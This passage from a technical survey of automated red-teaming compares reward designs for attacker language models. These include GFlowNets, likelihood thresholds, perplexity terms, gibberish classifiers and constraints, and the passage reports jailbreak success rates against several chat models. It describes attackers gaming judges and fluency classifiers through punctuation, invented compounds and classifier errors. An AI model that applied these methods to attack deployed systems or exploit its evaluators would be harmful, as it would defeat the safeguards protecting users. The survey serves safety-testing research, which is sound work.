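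In the first stage, each extra nat of log-likelihood raises the reward, but in the second, a prompt that barely clears the threshold counts as much as one that clears it by 50 nats. The threshold still favours short prompts because it applies to the whole prompt's log-probability.

The second stage is quick because it needs no new responses from the target. Against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, it took about two hours, after almost 42 hours of GFlowNet training. It also made a large difference to success rates. The next table shows these rates for attackers trained against a small Gemma model, when tested on that model and three others. Each figure is an average over five runs of 1,024 prompts.

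| Attacker | Gemma 2B (trained against) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| The same with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet with smoothing | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

Plain reinforcement learning reached a 98.5% success rate by writing almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt usually failed against other models. Lee and colleagues suggest that the GFlowNet alone did badly because successes against safety-trained targets are rare, which leaves little reward to learn from. Smoothing can still work because even a small share of the many stored prompts is enough for fine-tuning. They collected 9,021 usable prompts against Llama 2 this way, while the method with novelty rewards produced none. An attacker trained against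 Llama 2 also succeeded with 65% of its prompts against GPT-4o.

These results are good evidence for the combination of GFlowNet training and smoothing, but weaker evidence about the likelihood term. The main experiments vary β and never remove the reference probability. They measure the success rate and how much the prompts differ in meaning, not how readable they are. For the safety-trained targets, the Llama Guard classifier both supplied the reward and judged the final prompts, so any classifier errors the attacker learned to exploit would count as successes.

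*Active Attacks* keeps the reference probability as a factor in the reward, but fixes γ at 1 and uses the judge's average score instead of its average logarithm. It periodically safety-trains the target on the attacks found so far and restarts the attacker from the reference model. The judge's part of the reward therefore changes between rounds while the reference part stays the same, and the restart discards any drift in the attacker's language.

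Using the plain score instead of its logarithm also changes how well the reference term protects against incoherent prompts. Suppose the judge scores the response to a coherent prompt at 0.01 because it is a refusal, and the response to a jumbled prompt at 0.25. At β = 0.1, this difference adds 32 nats to the jumbled prompt's relative reward in the logarithmic version used by Lee and colleagues, but only 2.4 nats in the plain-score version used by *Active Attacks*. If γ is 1 and the jumbled prompt's log-probability under the reference model is 20 nats lower, the jumbled prompt gets the higher reward only in the logarithmic version. That version therefore needs a stronger reference term early in training, when most coherent prompts still draw refusals.

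### Sums, averages and the least likely tokens

A likelihood score reduces a prompt's token log-probabilities to one number, and different ways of doing this can make the same prompt look more or less likely. The prompts in this table are invented, and all figures are in nats.

| Prompt | Sum | Average per token | Average of the two least likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens at −3 | −30 | −3 | −3 |
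| Eight tokens at −1.5 and two at −9 | −30 | −3 | −9 |
| Ten junk tokens at −13.8 | −138 | −13.8 | −13.8 |
| Sixty tokens at −3 | −180 | −3 | −3 |

The first two prompts have the same sum and perplexity, and only the last column shows the second prompt's two improbable tokens.

The other two rows show how a cutoff on the sum can fail. A cutoff of −150, which Kwon and colleagues give as an example, would reject the fluent 60-token prompt, at −180, and accept ten tokens of junk, at −138. A cutoff on the average, which amounts to a cutoff on perplexity, would handle both correctly but couldn't tell the first two prompts apart.

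The rule that Kwon and colleagues adopt looks only at the k tokens to which the reference model gives the lowest probability:

M(x) = average of log π₀(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over the k least likely tokens

A prompt keeps its judge score if M(x) is at or above a threshold T; otherwise its score drops to zero. M(x) comes from research on detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. Kwon and colleagues set k to 7 and found the best balance between success and variety with T at about −10, which corresponds to a probability of one in 22,000.

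The threshold T and k both affect how strict the rule is. With T at −20 or below, the rule let through so many prompts that the attacker found no successful attacks, as had happened with no constraint. With k at 1, a single rare token can disqualify a prompt, and the resulting attacks contained no proper nouns or other improbable words. The number of distinct attacks grew with k and levelled off at about 6. If T stays the same, a larger k makes the rule more lenient because it averages the least likely tokens with more likely ones. Extending k to the whole prompt would turn the rule into a perplexity cutoff, which at T = −10 would allow perplexities up to 22,000.

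The rule is much less sensitive to prompt length than the sum of log-probabilities, and Kwon and colleagues describe it as robust to length, but length still has an effect. Suppose that in ordinary text one token in ten has a log-probability of −8 and the others have −2. The seven least likely tokens average −3.7 in a 20-token prompt and −8 in a 70-token one, because the longer prompt contains more of the rare tokens. Both prompts pass a cutoff of −10 on this average. Their sums are −52 and −182, so a cutoff of −150 on the sum would reject the longer prompt.

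A fixed k also lets a prompt pass with some junk in it. If each junk token has a log-probability of −13.8 and every other token has −3, a prompt with four junk tokens has an M of −9.2 and passes, while one with five has an M of −10.7 and fails. This allowance may be useful. The misspelt complaint to a railway's help assistant, from the KL section, was 30 nats less probable than its clean version. If those 30 nats are spread over several tokens, the complaint passes the threshold and gets no further penalty for its spelling. These scores, like the KL penalty, don't catch repetition inside a prompt.

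### Testing the rule against the alternatives

Kwon and colleagues compared four rewards, using an attacker and a target with 1.5 billion parameters each. For each reward, they generated 1,024 prompts and counted a prompt as successful if the judge's average score over five responses exceeded 0.5. They then grouped similar successful prompts and counted the groups, which they call unique attacks.

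They ran the comparison with two training losses. One was trajectory balance, as in the work of Lee and colleagues. It depends on Z, the sum of rewards over every possible prompt, which is hard to estimate. Their own loss takes two prompts from the same batch and compares them:

loss(x₁, x₂) = [log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(W(x₁)/W(x₂))]²

Z cancels out, and the ideal attacker is the same as before. The results, in unique attacks, were as follows.

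| Reward | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Judge score times reference likelihood | 14 | 20 |
| Judge score, with a cutoff on summed log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Judge score, with a cutoff on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Replacing the likelihood factor with a cutoff of either kind gives the largest gain. When the reward is multiplied by likelihood, a GFlowNet must write a prompt 22,000 times less often than an equally successful one that is 10 nats more probable. With a cutoff, it should write both equally often if both pass. The sampler then has many more attacks to choose from, most of which would have been too improbable to appear among 1,024 samples under the likelihood-weighted reward.

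The advantage of the least-likely-token rule over the summed cutoff is less consistent. The rule produced 30 more unique attacks with the pairwise loss but only 2 more with trajectory balance. Three trials of the complete system averaged 134 unique attacks with a standard deviation of about 13, so a difference of 2 is well within the variation between trials. The difference of 30 looks like a real improvement, although these are single counts. Kwon and colleagues also tried a range of thresholds for both rules with their full method, and report that the summed cutoff performed worse overall and depended more on the exact threshold.

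This comparison may have put the likelihood factor at a disadvantage. The paper gives that reward as a product without exponents. If both exponents were 1, improving the judge's score from 0.25 to 0.9 would add only 1.3 nats to the log-reward, while ordinary differences in length can change the log-likelihood by tens of nats. Lee and colleagues mostly used values of β that raise the judge's score to the 10th power or higher. Kwon and colleagues did run Lee's GFlowNet code separately, and it found about 18 unique attacks with a 94% success rate. Their description of that baseline includes trajectory balance with stored prompts but omits the smoothing stage, which contributed much of the performance in the original experiments.

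The complete system kept a 93% success rate. Plain reinforcement learning reached 92% but found only three unique attacks. The complete system also ignores pairs of prompts with nearly equal rewards, which reduces the effect of noise in the judge's scores. With the pairwise loss, this raised the number of unique attacks from 108 to 121. When Kwon and colleagues scored the attacks with ShieldGemma, a safety classifier not used in training, the success rate was 94% and the number of unique attacks was 107. The attacks were therefore not just exploiting quirks of the original judge, though this check would miss errors common to both classifiers.

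### A realism loss without reinforcement learning

How much a likelihood term can help depends on where the prompts start. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) adjust a prompt's tokens directly, using gradients passed back through the judge and the target, which requires the weights of both. They optimise six tokens at a time and begin with equal probabilities for all tokens, so the starting point isn't fluent.

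Their realism loss adds the average negative log-probability of the prompt under a pretrained language model. This is the cross-entropy term of the KL penalty, without the entropy term. The loss lowered the mean log perplexity of the prompts from 11.18 to 7.94, or from a perplexity of about 72,000 to 2,800. Two of the researchers rated 50 prompts from each method for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.73 to 2.29. Many of the prompts still had repeated words or words run together.

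By comparison, a reinforcement-learning attacker that started from a pretrained model had a log perplexity of 4.77 and a perfect coherence rating of 5.00. Most of the readability thus came from the pretrained weights, and a strong likelihood term could not replace them. A variant that trained a pretrained model by gradients was rated 2.89, which shows that training can also make a pretrained model less coherent.

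With the realism loss, the share of prompts that were unique and drew an unsafe response rose from 33% to 86%. A separate classifier that read both prompt and response judged whether the response was unsafe. Wichers and colleagues attribute the increase to greater variety. The reinforcement-learning attacker scored 11%, partly because it repeated prompts. Doubling its sample from 200 prompts to 400 added only two successful ones.

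### ASTPrompter: perplexity under the target

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures likelihood with the target's own probabilities. The idea comes from adaptive stress testing, which engineers use in aviation and autonomous driving to find likely failures. An adversary disturbs a simulated system step by step. It earns a bonus if the system fails and partial credit if the run ends close to a failure. At all other steps, it earns the log-probability of the disturbance it chose. Adding up these log-probabilities favours failures reached through ordinary sequences of events over those reached through freak ones.

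For a language model, a disturbance becomes an utterance in a conversation, and a failure becomes toxic text. With p for the target, a for the attacker's utterance and c for the conversation so far, the reward is

r = w₁ · tox(reply) + w₂ · tox(a and reply together) + w₃ · log p(a | c) / length(a)

Here tox is the judge's toxicity score, and the w's are weights. The last term is negative log perplexity. Ordinary stress testing adds log-probabilities without averaging them. This reward divides by length, so a long utterance is penalized no more than an equally predictable short one.

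The main experiments use GPT-2 as attacker and target, with some runs on the larger GPT-2 XL. Training works with pairs:

1. A non-toxic conversation from Reddit provides the opening.
2. The attacker writes two possible continuations, and the target replies to each.
3. The reward determines which of the two is better.
4. Both conversations continue in the same way for a few turns, which produces more pairs.
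5. The attacker's weights change to favour the better utterance in each pair, and a new round of conversations begins.

The update is a method called identity preference optimisation. With a⁺ for the better utterance, a⁻ for the other and π₀ for the attacker's starting model, its loss is

[log(π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻)) − 1/(2β)]²

At β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when training has raised the log-probability of the better utterance by 5 nats more than that of the worse one. This fixed target limits how far the attacker moves from its starting model, so it helps safeguard the attacker's language alongside the perplexity term. The loss depends on which utterance in a pair ranks higher but not on the margin, so the reward weights affect training only where they change that ranking.

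Toxic replies are rare at first, so Hardy and colleagues replace some pairs with examples from a public collection of prompts known to provoke toxicity. They cut each prompt at a random point and treat its real ending as better than whatever the attacker writes. Removing these examples lowered the share of toxic replies from 33% to 24%.

### The trade between perplexity and success

The table gives the results with GPT-2 as the target. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean log perplexity that Hardy and colleagues report, and a reply counts as toxic if its score exceeds 0.5.

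| Source of the utterances | Mean log perplexity | Perplexity | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 3.08 | 22 | 2.7% |
| Full method | 3.10 | 22 | 33.3% |
| Without the perplexity term | 3.97 | 53 | 74.9% |
| Without the perplexity term or the example prompts | 4.00 | 54 | 83.2% |
| Supervised training on the example prompts | 4.05 | 57 | 11.4% |
| Human-written provocations | 4.45 | 85 | 4.3% |

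The full method drew about twelve times as many toxic replies as the untrained model at almost exactly the same perplexity. Dropping the perplexity term more than doubled the success rate again, but it also lowered the log-likelihood of the attacker's utterances by 0.88 nats per token. Over a 20-token utterance, that comes to 17.5 nats, which makes the utterance about 40 million times less likely. In Hardy and colleagues' example, the attacker without the perplexity term soon produces a list of sexual words and profanity.

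This comparison isolates the effect of a likelihood term better than most, because the team removed only that term and retrained. However, it used a single random seed and models that were already old and had no safety training. A 2025 revision used larger models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, tested transfer between models, and mapped the trade-off frontier between perplexity and success, which the 2024 version had left for future work.

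A low-perplexity utterance can still be harmful. With the full method, the judge rated 86% of exchanges toxic when it scored the utterance and reply together, but only 33% of the replies toxic by themselves. So more than half of the exchanges were rated toxic only when the attacker's words were included. The reward encourages this through the weight w₂, but setting w₂ to zero cut the share of toxic replies to 4.5%, barely above the untrained model. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker mostly uses toxic input to get toxic output, and suggest penalising the attacker's own toxicity in later work.

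The reward also keeps rising as an utterance becomes more predictable, however predictable it already is. With GPT-2 XL in both roles, mean log perplexity fell to 1.24, compared with 3.46 for text that untrained GPT-2 wrote against the same target. At 1.24, the model is typically about as uncertain of each token as if it were choosing among three or four equally likely options. Hardy and colleagues found these conversations more fluent than the others. But in the most predictable utterances, log perplexity was about 0.001, so the model was almost certain of nearly every token. Such text probably repeats something earlier in the conversation. If all utterances above a likelihood threshold received the same likelihood score, there would be no incentive to make them this predictable.

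### Which model should supply the probabilities

Scoring prompts under the target model is easiest to interpret when the target simply continues text, as GPT-2 does. The score then measures how likely the target is to produce the attacker's words itself, so a low-perplexity attack shows a way the model could reach toxic output without an adversary. Hardy and colleagues are interested in this kind of failure. The score is harder to interpret for a chat model, because later training usually teaches it to predict replies and not users' messages. The probability it gives to a question is therefore a rather indirect measure of what happens in actual use.

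Even for GPT-2, a prompt's likelihood under the target differs from how likely people are to write it. The human-written provocations in the table had a perplexity of 85, almost four times that of GPT-2's own text. A reward for low perplexity therefore pushes the attacker to write more like the target and, in this case, less like people trying to provoke it.

This approach also has practical drawbacks. The developer needs the target's probabilities for the attacker's text, while the other reinforcement-learning designs need only the target's responses. Hardy and colleagues also retrained their attacker for each new target. A small attacker may struggle to learn which text is likely under a larger target. Text from a GPT-2 attacker trained against GPT-2 XL had a log perplexity of 3.55 under that target, compared with 3.46 for GPT-2 without attack training and 1.24 for a GPT-2 XL attacker.

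The reference model is usually the attacker's own starting point, so its probabilities are easy to obtain and don't change with the target. To adapt an attacker to a new target, Lee and colleagues therefore reuse the stored prompts and their reference probabilities, collect new responses and judge scores, and repeat only the smoothing stage. As with the KL penalty, though, any gaps in the reference model carry over to a score based on its probabilities.

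Scoring prompts with a third model, neither target nor attacker, would let the developer choose one that measures fluency better. Hardy and colleagues observe that larger models' perplexity matches people's sense of fluency more closely. In their examples, a GPT-2 attacker stayed on a consistent topic when GPT-2 XL supplied the probabilities, but produced unstructured abuse when GPT-2 did. The target changed along with the scorer, so either change could have caused the improvement. Utterances from the XL attacker also had low perplexity under the smaller GPT-2. This suggests that the perplexities of closely related models agree fairly well, and that a stronger related model could be used for scoring when the target's probabilities are unavailable.

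The text that precedes a prompt can matter as much as the choice of scoring model. Hardy and colleagues score each utterance given the conversation so far, so a short follow-up question can be highly probable even if it would make no sense as an opening. Lee and colleagues score each prompt without any preceding text. For a help assistant, a developer could put a description of the service and a few real customer messages before the prompt, or fine-tune the scoring model on such messages. Likelihood would then come closer to measuring realism, and a misspelt complaint might score better than a polished sentence on an unrelated topic.

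## Gibberish classifiers, format rules and hard constraints

A developer can use a classifier trained to recognise gibberish instead of inferring fluency from token probabilities. Hong and colleagues used one in their instruction-following experiments. Their KL penalty was too weak to offset their two novelty rewards and entropy bonus, all of which favour unusual text.

One novelty reward falls as a prompt shares more short word sequences with earlier prompts. The other falls as the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, gets closer to those of earlier prompts. A new string of random characters shares no word sequences with earlier prompts, so it earns the highest possible value of the first reward.

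Diversity measures have the same weakness when researchers use them to compare finished attackers. In *GenBreak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker against image generators and compared it with several earlier methods. One of these, MMA-Diffusion, searches for effective token combinations without regard to fluency, and its prompts are often random mixtures of words and symbols. Its prompts had the most varied wording of any method's in every category of harm, but at most 1.4% of them got a harmful image past the safety filters.

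### A penalty for gibberish

The penalty used by Hong and colleagues is

G(x) = −P(x is gibberish)

The probability comes from a public classifier that separates clean text from keyboard noise, word salad and mild gibberish. Its documentation gives "I love this website" as an example of clean text and "Madhur study in a teacher" as an example of mild gibberish. With the penalty included, the full objective is

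maximise E[R(y) + G(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ_E log π(x) + λ_B B₁(x) + λ_C B₂(x)]

Here B₁ and B₂ are the novelty rewards for wording and meaning, and −λ_E log π(x) is the entropy bonus. The judge's score, the gibberish penalty and the two novelty rewards each have a weight of 1, far more than the entropy bonus or the KL penalty. The gibberish penalty can therefore lower a prompt's total reward by at most one point, which the two novelty rewards together can offset.

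Hong and colleagues describe the penalty as easy to optimise and report that all their methods reached −0.1 or better, which means the average probability of gibberish was at most 10%. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but the explanation beside it fits only this reading.) An attacker could reach that average by writing prompts that are all slightly odd, or by writing nine perfect prompts for every one that is pure noise. The figure also comes from the classifier that the attacker trained against, so a low probability may not mean that people would find the prompts readable.

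Some of the published prompts suggest the two can differ. The paper prints 14 different prompts from the attack on Llama 2, which used the same set-up. Ten are short, readable questions. The other four are long rambles whose clauses don't fit together, and one repeats the words "in any way" five times.

### Getting past the classifier

Wang and colleagues found a more systematic way around the same classifier. They also rewarded their attacker for diversity, and it learned to abuse punctuation to make its prompts look more varied. The classifier did not detect this, so they added a separate reward term to regulate the use of symbols.

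Punctuation works because it can break up the word pairs that the wording reward uses to measure overlap. A ten-word prompt contains nine pairs of neighbouring words, and putting a punctuation mark between every two words breaks all nine if the measure counts each mark as a token. The prompt then looks new even if the attacker has written the same ten words many times. The classifier's training examples may have included few or no prompts like this, because none of its three kinds of gibberish describes a normal sentence with too many symbols.

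Results in *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) point to a similar problem with hyphens and word boundaries. Zhao's team retrained the curiosity-driven attacker from Hong's team, including its gibberish penalty, and printed ten of its successful prompts. Six contain long chains of hyphenated words, words run together without spaces, or invented words. A made-up compound counts as new under any measure that compares words, and the rest of the sentence can stay grammatical.

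A learned fluency score can therefore be exploited in the same way as the judge. Adding a classifier makes the search harder, because a prompt must now get a high score from one model and a low score from another. But if any unreadable text passes both, training will favour it. The symbol rule blocks one kind of unreadable text but not others, such as invented compounds. A developer can look for these by scoring the finished prompts with a second gibberish classifier that wasn't used in training, and by reading a random sample.

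### Format rules

Simple rules written in code avoid the problem of a learned score because they check an exact condition. Perez and colleagues wanted questions, so they gave a reward of −3 to any output without a question mark. Their ordinary reward couldn't be negative, so a valid question scored at least three points more than an invalid output, whatever the target replied. The gibberish penalty gives no such guarantee, because other terms in the reward can outweigh its one point.

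Format rules check very little. A string of random words with a question mark at the end passes the question-mark rule. Such rules are most useful for excluding outputs that can't serve as test cases at all, such as an empty prompt or one with no extractable attack. Limits on generation can also prevent some unusable outputs. Zhao and colleagues ended the attacker's output at the first line break or after 50 tokens, which prevented very long prompts.

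A rule can also control a bonus instead of a penalty. Wang and colleagues wanted prompts that did not depend on explicit words, so they gave extra reward to prompts containing no word from a fixed list. They multiplied this bonus by the harmfulness score. The attacker could have earned a flat bonus by writing harmless prompts. The same multiplication would work for fluency, letting a developer reward readable prompts only to the extent that they succeed.

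### Why a fixed weight can fail

With a weighted sum, a prompt's good scores on some terms can offset a bad score on another. Hong and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, because someone has to tune the novelty weights to keep novelty from dominating, and the right values may depend on the model and the task. They suggest switching to an algorithm that optimises the main reward first.

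The next table uses invented scores to show how the sum can go wrong. Novelty scores run from 0 to 1. The misspelt complaint is the kind of message a railway's help assistant might receive.

| Prompt | Judge's score | New wording | New meaning | P(gibberish) | Sum with all weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent attack | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Jumble | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
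| Misspelt complaint | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.05 |

The jumble gets the highest total even though the classifier gives it a 90% probability of being gibberish and the judge gives it a low score. Its lead in novelty adds 1.35 points, more than it loses in the other two columns. A rule that rejects any prompt with a gibberish probability above 0.1 would exclude it, however novel it was.

Raising the weight on the gibberish penalty from 1 to 1.06 would also put the fluent attack ahead. But if the judge mistakenly scored the jumble at 0.60, the weight would have to be 1.47. A developer who sets the weight before training has to guess how large the judge's errors and the novelty rewards will be. With a threshold, the developer doesn't have to guess, because no other reward can make up for gibberish.

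The threshold also rejects the misspelt complaint, which a real passenger might send and which works as well as the fluent attack. Under the weighted sum, that prompt loses some reward for its spelling but still scores close to the fluent one. A looser threshold of 0.5 would keep the complaint and still reject the jumble. The developer has to choose the threshold by looking at how the classifier scores real user messages.

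### Turning rewards into constraints

Zhao and colleagues replace part of the weighted sum with constraints. Their attacker maximises the two novelty rewards and the entropy bonus, minus the KL penalty. The judge's score and the gibberish score leave the reward and become conditions:

- the average probability that a response is toxic must be at least 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the run;
- the average probability that a prompt is gibberish must be at most 0.1.

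There is arguably little reason to prefer a response with a toxicity score of 0.96 to one with 0.83, since both are failures and the classifier is imperfect. When toxicity is treated as a constraint, the attacker gains nothing by raising the average score past the threshold and can concentrate on finding different attacks. A fluency constraint likewise stops pushing the attacker towards cleaner prose once the prompts are clean enough, whereas a fixed penalty keeps pushing it towards whatever the classifier considers cleanest.

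To train under these conditions, they give each constraint a multiplier, λ, that acts as an adjustable weight. The training objective is

E[N(x)] − λ_s · (d − average toxicity) − λ_g · (average gibberish − 0.1)

where N(x) stands for everything the attacker maximises and d is the toxicity threshold. Training changes the attacker to raise this quantity and changes the multipliers to lower it. After each batch of prompts, a multiplier changes roughly as follows:

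λ ← λ · exp(0.2 · λ · v)

Here v is the amount by which the batch average violates the constraint, so it is negative when the attacker satisfies the constraint with room to spare. Both multipliers start at 1 and can rise to at most 10.

In the example above, suppose the constraint on gibberish replaces the fixed weight and the attacker writes only the jumble. The average probability of gibberish is then 0.9, so v is 0.8, and one update raises the multiplier from 1 to 1.17, above the 1.06 needed for the fluent attack to earn more reward. If the attacker then switches entirely to the fluent attack, v becomes −0.05 and the multiplier falls by about 1% per update. After about nine updates it drops below 1.06, and the jumble earns more reward again.

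Real training changes an attacker more gradually, but Zhao and colleagues did observe such waves. The toxicity of the responses swung above and below the threshold, and the toxicity multiplier followed after a short delay. The gibberish multiplier had smaller waves. They consider the waves useful because each one pushes the attacker to look for new topics, and the product of red-teaming is the collection of prompts, not the final attacker. At the start of training, when successes were rare, the toxicity multiplier quickly reached its maximum, so the attacker learned to succeed first and to vary its prompts later.

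The constraints apply to averages over a batch, not to each prompt. An attacker could write the jumble 6% of the time and the fluent attack the rest of the time, and still meet the limit of 0.1. A developer who wants no gibberish in the final collection still has to filter it prompt by prompt.

The paper's formula for gibberish also contains a mistake. It defines the cost as minus the probability that a prompt is clean. This is never positive, so it could never exceed the limit of 0.1. The constraint would therefore have no effect, and its multiplier could only shrink. The multiplier's oscillations and a setting named "not_clean" both suggest that the code used one minus that probability.

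### What the constraints achieved

Zhao and colleagues used a small GPT-2 model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, as both attacker and target. Each run produced about half a million prompts, and the results below are averages over three runs. To compare methods at similar success rates, they adjusted the weight on the judge's score in the curiosity-driven method. The last column shows how much the prompts' wording overlaps with a published set of toxic queries that the researchers describe as created by experts.

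| Method | Attack success rate | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Overlap with expert queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.010 | 0.170 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Curiosity-driven, weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.076 | 0.043 |
| Constrained, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.110 | 0.053 |
| Curiosity-driven, weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.084 | 0.040 |
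| Constrained, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.123 | 0.070 |
| Curiosity-driven, weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| Constrained, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.128 | 0.067 |

At each level of success, the constrained attacker wrote more varied prompts than the curiosity-driven one, especially in meaning. Its success rate also stayed close to the chosen threshold. With the weighted sum, raising the judge's weight from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the success rate by 25 percentage points, which nobody could have predicted from the weights alone. Against safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, the curiosity-driven attacker's success rate dropped sharply at its default weight, while the constrained attacker could compensate by raising its multiplier.

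The last column comes closest to measuring realism in the paper. The constrained attacker's wording was closer to the expert queries than that of the other trained attackers, but all the trained attackers were much further from those queries than the untrained model. Training therefore moved the prompts away from how people phrase such requests, even though every run except plain reinforcement learning included a term to discourage gibberish. Overlap in wording is a crude measure, however, and the untrained model's prompts almost never worked, so some of this distance may be necessary for an attack to succeed.

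Treating gibberish as a constraint does not account for the gains. Zhao and colleagues tested this by putting the gibberish score back into the reward and changing nothing else. At a threshold of 0.7, the success rate fell from 68.6% to 68.1% and the variety of wording from 0.83 to 0.81, and changes in the other measures were similarly small. They interpret this as a slight advantage for the constraint, but the differences are within the reported errors. The result is plausible, since the fixed penalty used by Hong and colleagues had already reduced the average probability of gibberish to about 0.1, the same value the constraint requires.

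Part of the improvement in variety came from a change to the novelty reward. The original compares each prompt with the average of all earlier ones. After 100,000 prompts, one more hardly changes that average, so an attacker can repeat the same unusual prompt and keep earning the reward. The new version compares each prompt with only the 16 most similar earlier ones, so after 16 copies the reward for novelty of meaning is at its minimum. Adding this reward to the curiosity-driven attacker closed somewhat less than half of the gap in variety of meaning at a success rate of about 48%. With the judge's weight at 0.4, the change also cut the success rate from 69% to 48%, which shows how fragile a weighted sum can be.

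Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a threshold on the judge's score reduces exploitation of the judge's errors. They scored the responses again with a second classifier, and among attackers with similar success rates, the constrained one kept more of its successes. The idea makes sense, but the evidence is hard to assess because the main text and the appendix name different classifiers for this test, and the one in the main text was built to detect hate speech in Danish.

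### Readable questions with harmless answers

Fluency terms and constraints act on the prompt, so they can't correct a judge that misclassifies the response. The clearest cases are the polite, muddled answers that Hong and colleagues got from Llama 2 with readable questions. One answer was that cats can't be friends with humans because they are not sentient, and the judge gave it a toxicity probability of 98.7%.

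These responses arose partly because Llama 2 was instructed to explain why a question makes no sense instead of answering it. The attacker found slightly odd questions that triggered such explanations, which often state that some group or animal cannot do something. The judge was trained on machine-generated hate speech, much of it implicit, and sentences about what a group cannot do may resemble it. If so, the attacker was exploiting a cautious instruction and an oversensitive classifier rather than eliciting toxicity.

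Zhao and colleagues used the same classifier and got similar results. The three successes they print for plain reinforcement learning against Llama 2 are all the same refusal to define a swear word, with a toxicity score of 79%. Llama 3's refusal to provide pictures of "naked beach cats" scored as high as 83%. Their constrained attacker also has doubtful successes, including a sarcastic remark about emergency calls that scored 76%.

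A stricter threshold on the judge's score would remove some of these cases, but the response about cats would pass even at 0.9. Using another judge may help more. When Hong and colleagues compared their main toxicity classifier with GPT-4 on responses from Dolly, the two agreed about three quarters of the time, which leaves many responses for a person to check. These cases are harder to spot in a list of results than gibberish prompts, because a readable question about cats looks like a valid test case until someone reads the answer.

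## Keeping prompts on topic

Red-teaming papers use several names for relevance, including consistency, faithfulness and intent alignment, and these names cover three different requirements. A prompt may have to serve an assigned test goal, fit the surrounding conversation or document, or keep the meaning of a request the attacker was told to rewrite.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a railway's help assistant will invent refund rules. In the conversation, a passenger has said that the train to Leeds was ten minutes late. The attacker has to rewrite the request "Promise me a full refund for a ten-minute delay." All the invented prompts below are fluent.

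| Prompt | Serves the goal | Fits the conversation | Keeps the request's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which platform does the next train to Leeds leave from? | no | yes | no |
| My bicycle never reached Cardiff. What refund do I get? | yes | no | no |
| What am I owed for a ten-minute delay? | yes | yes | no |
| Ten minutes late! Give me your word that I'll get all my money back. | yes | yes | yes |

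The question about what the passenger is owed is a good test of whether the assistant invents rules, but it is no longer a request for a promise, so a check on the request's meaning would reject it. A developer therefore has to decide which requirement matters before choosing a tool to enforce it.

### Giving the attacker a goal, a context or an answer

The simplest way to keep prompts on topic is to write the goal into the attacker's instructions, but this doesn't change the reward. If the judge rewards any kind of failure, training will favour whichever failure is easiest to cause, regardless of the instructions. The judge therefore needs the goal as well.

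To train on goals that have no reliable evaluator, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* uses a large language model to write a scoring rubric for each goal. A much smaller judge, or the target itself, then applies the rubric. The attacker can exploit anything the rubric leaves out. For example, if the rubric for the refund goal required only that the reply mention a refund and a sum of money, a reply that correctly refuses a £20 refund would pass.

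Context can go into the instructions in the same way. For example, Hardy and colleagues gave their attacker the conversation so far. AutoInject, an attacker that plants instructions in material the target reads, is also rewarded for leaving the user's own task intact.

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Atoxia*, give the attacker a harmful answer and train it to work backwards. The attacker reads the answer y\* and writes a question x together with an opening o for the target's reply. Its reward is

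r(x, o) = log p(y\* | x, o)

where p is the target's probability. The training objective also includes a KL penalty. This design needs no judge, because a question on another subject usually makes the chosen answer less probable. It does need the target's token probabilities during training.

An attacker could exploit this reward by copying the answer into the opening, since language models readily repeat text in their context. The KL penalty would probably do little to prevent this, because the reference model is also given the answer and may assign a copy fairly high probability. In one published example, the attacker's opening paraphrases the whole target answer. That answer is a single sentence that announces harmful help but gives none, so a high reward shows only that the target is likely to agree.

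The success rates depend heavily on how Du and colleagues measured them. Against Vicuna, an open chat model, 82.7% of first attempts succeeded according to a keyword list, but only 22.1% drew a response that GPT-4o classified as toxic. An untrained attacker in the same set-up reached 20.2% by the GPT-4o measure. On a second dataset, training raised success against Llama 3 from 17.0% to 41.5% but lowered it against Mistral from 42.2% to 28.6%. Neither measure checks whether the response resembles the answer the attacker was given, so the experiments don't show how well the method stays on topic.

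### Similarity to a goal or an example

A developer can also score relevance by comparing the embedding of the attacker's prompt with the embedding of either the goal or an example of an attack with that goal. The usual score is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical texts and tends to fall as their meanings diverge.

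The easiest way to get a high similarity score is to copy the goal word for word, with or without unrelated text added after it. A prompt that reverses the goal's meaning can also score high. "Promise me a full refund" and "Never promise me a full refund" share nearly all their words and will probably have similar embeddings. An indirect attack may score low even if it serves the goal well, because it may share little of the goal's wording or apparent meaning.

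Copying pays only if the attacker can earn reward without making the target fail. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compare each prompt with an example attack and rescale the cosine similarity c:

S = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(c − 0.75)))

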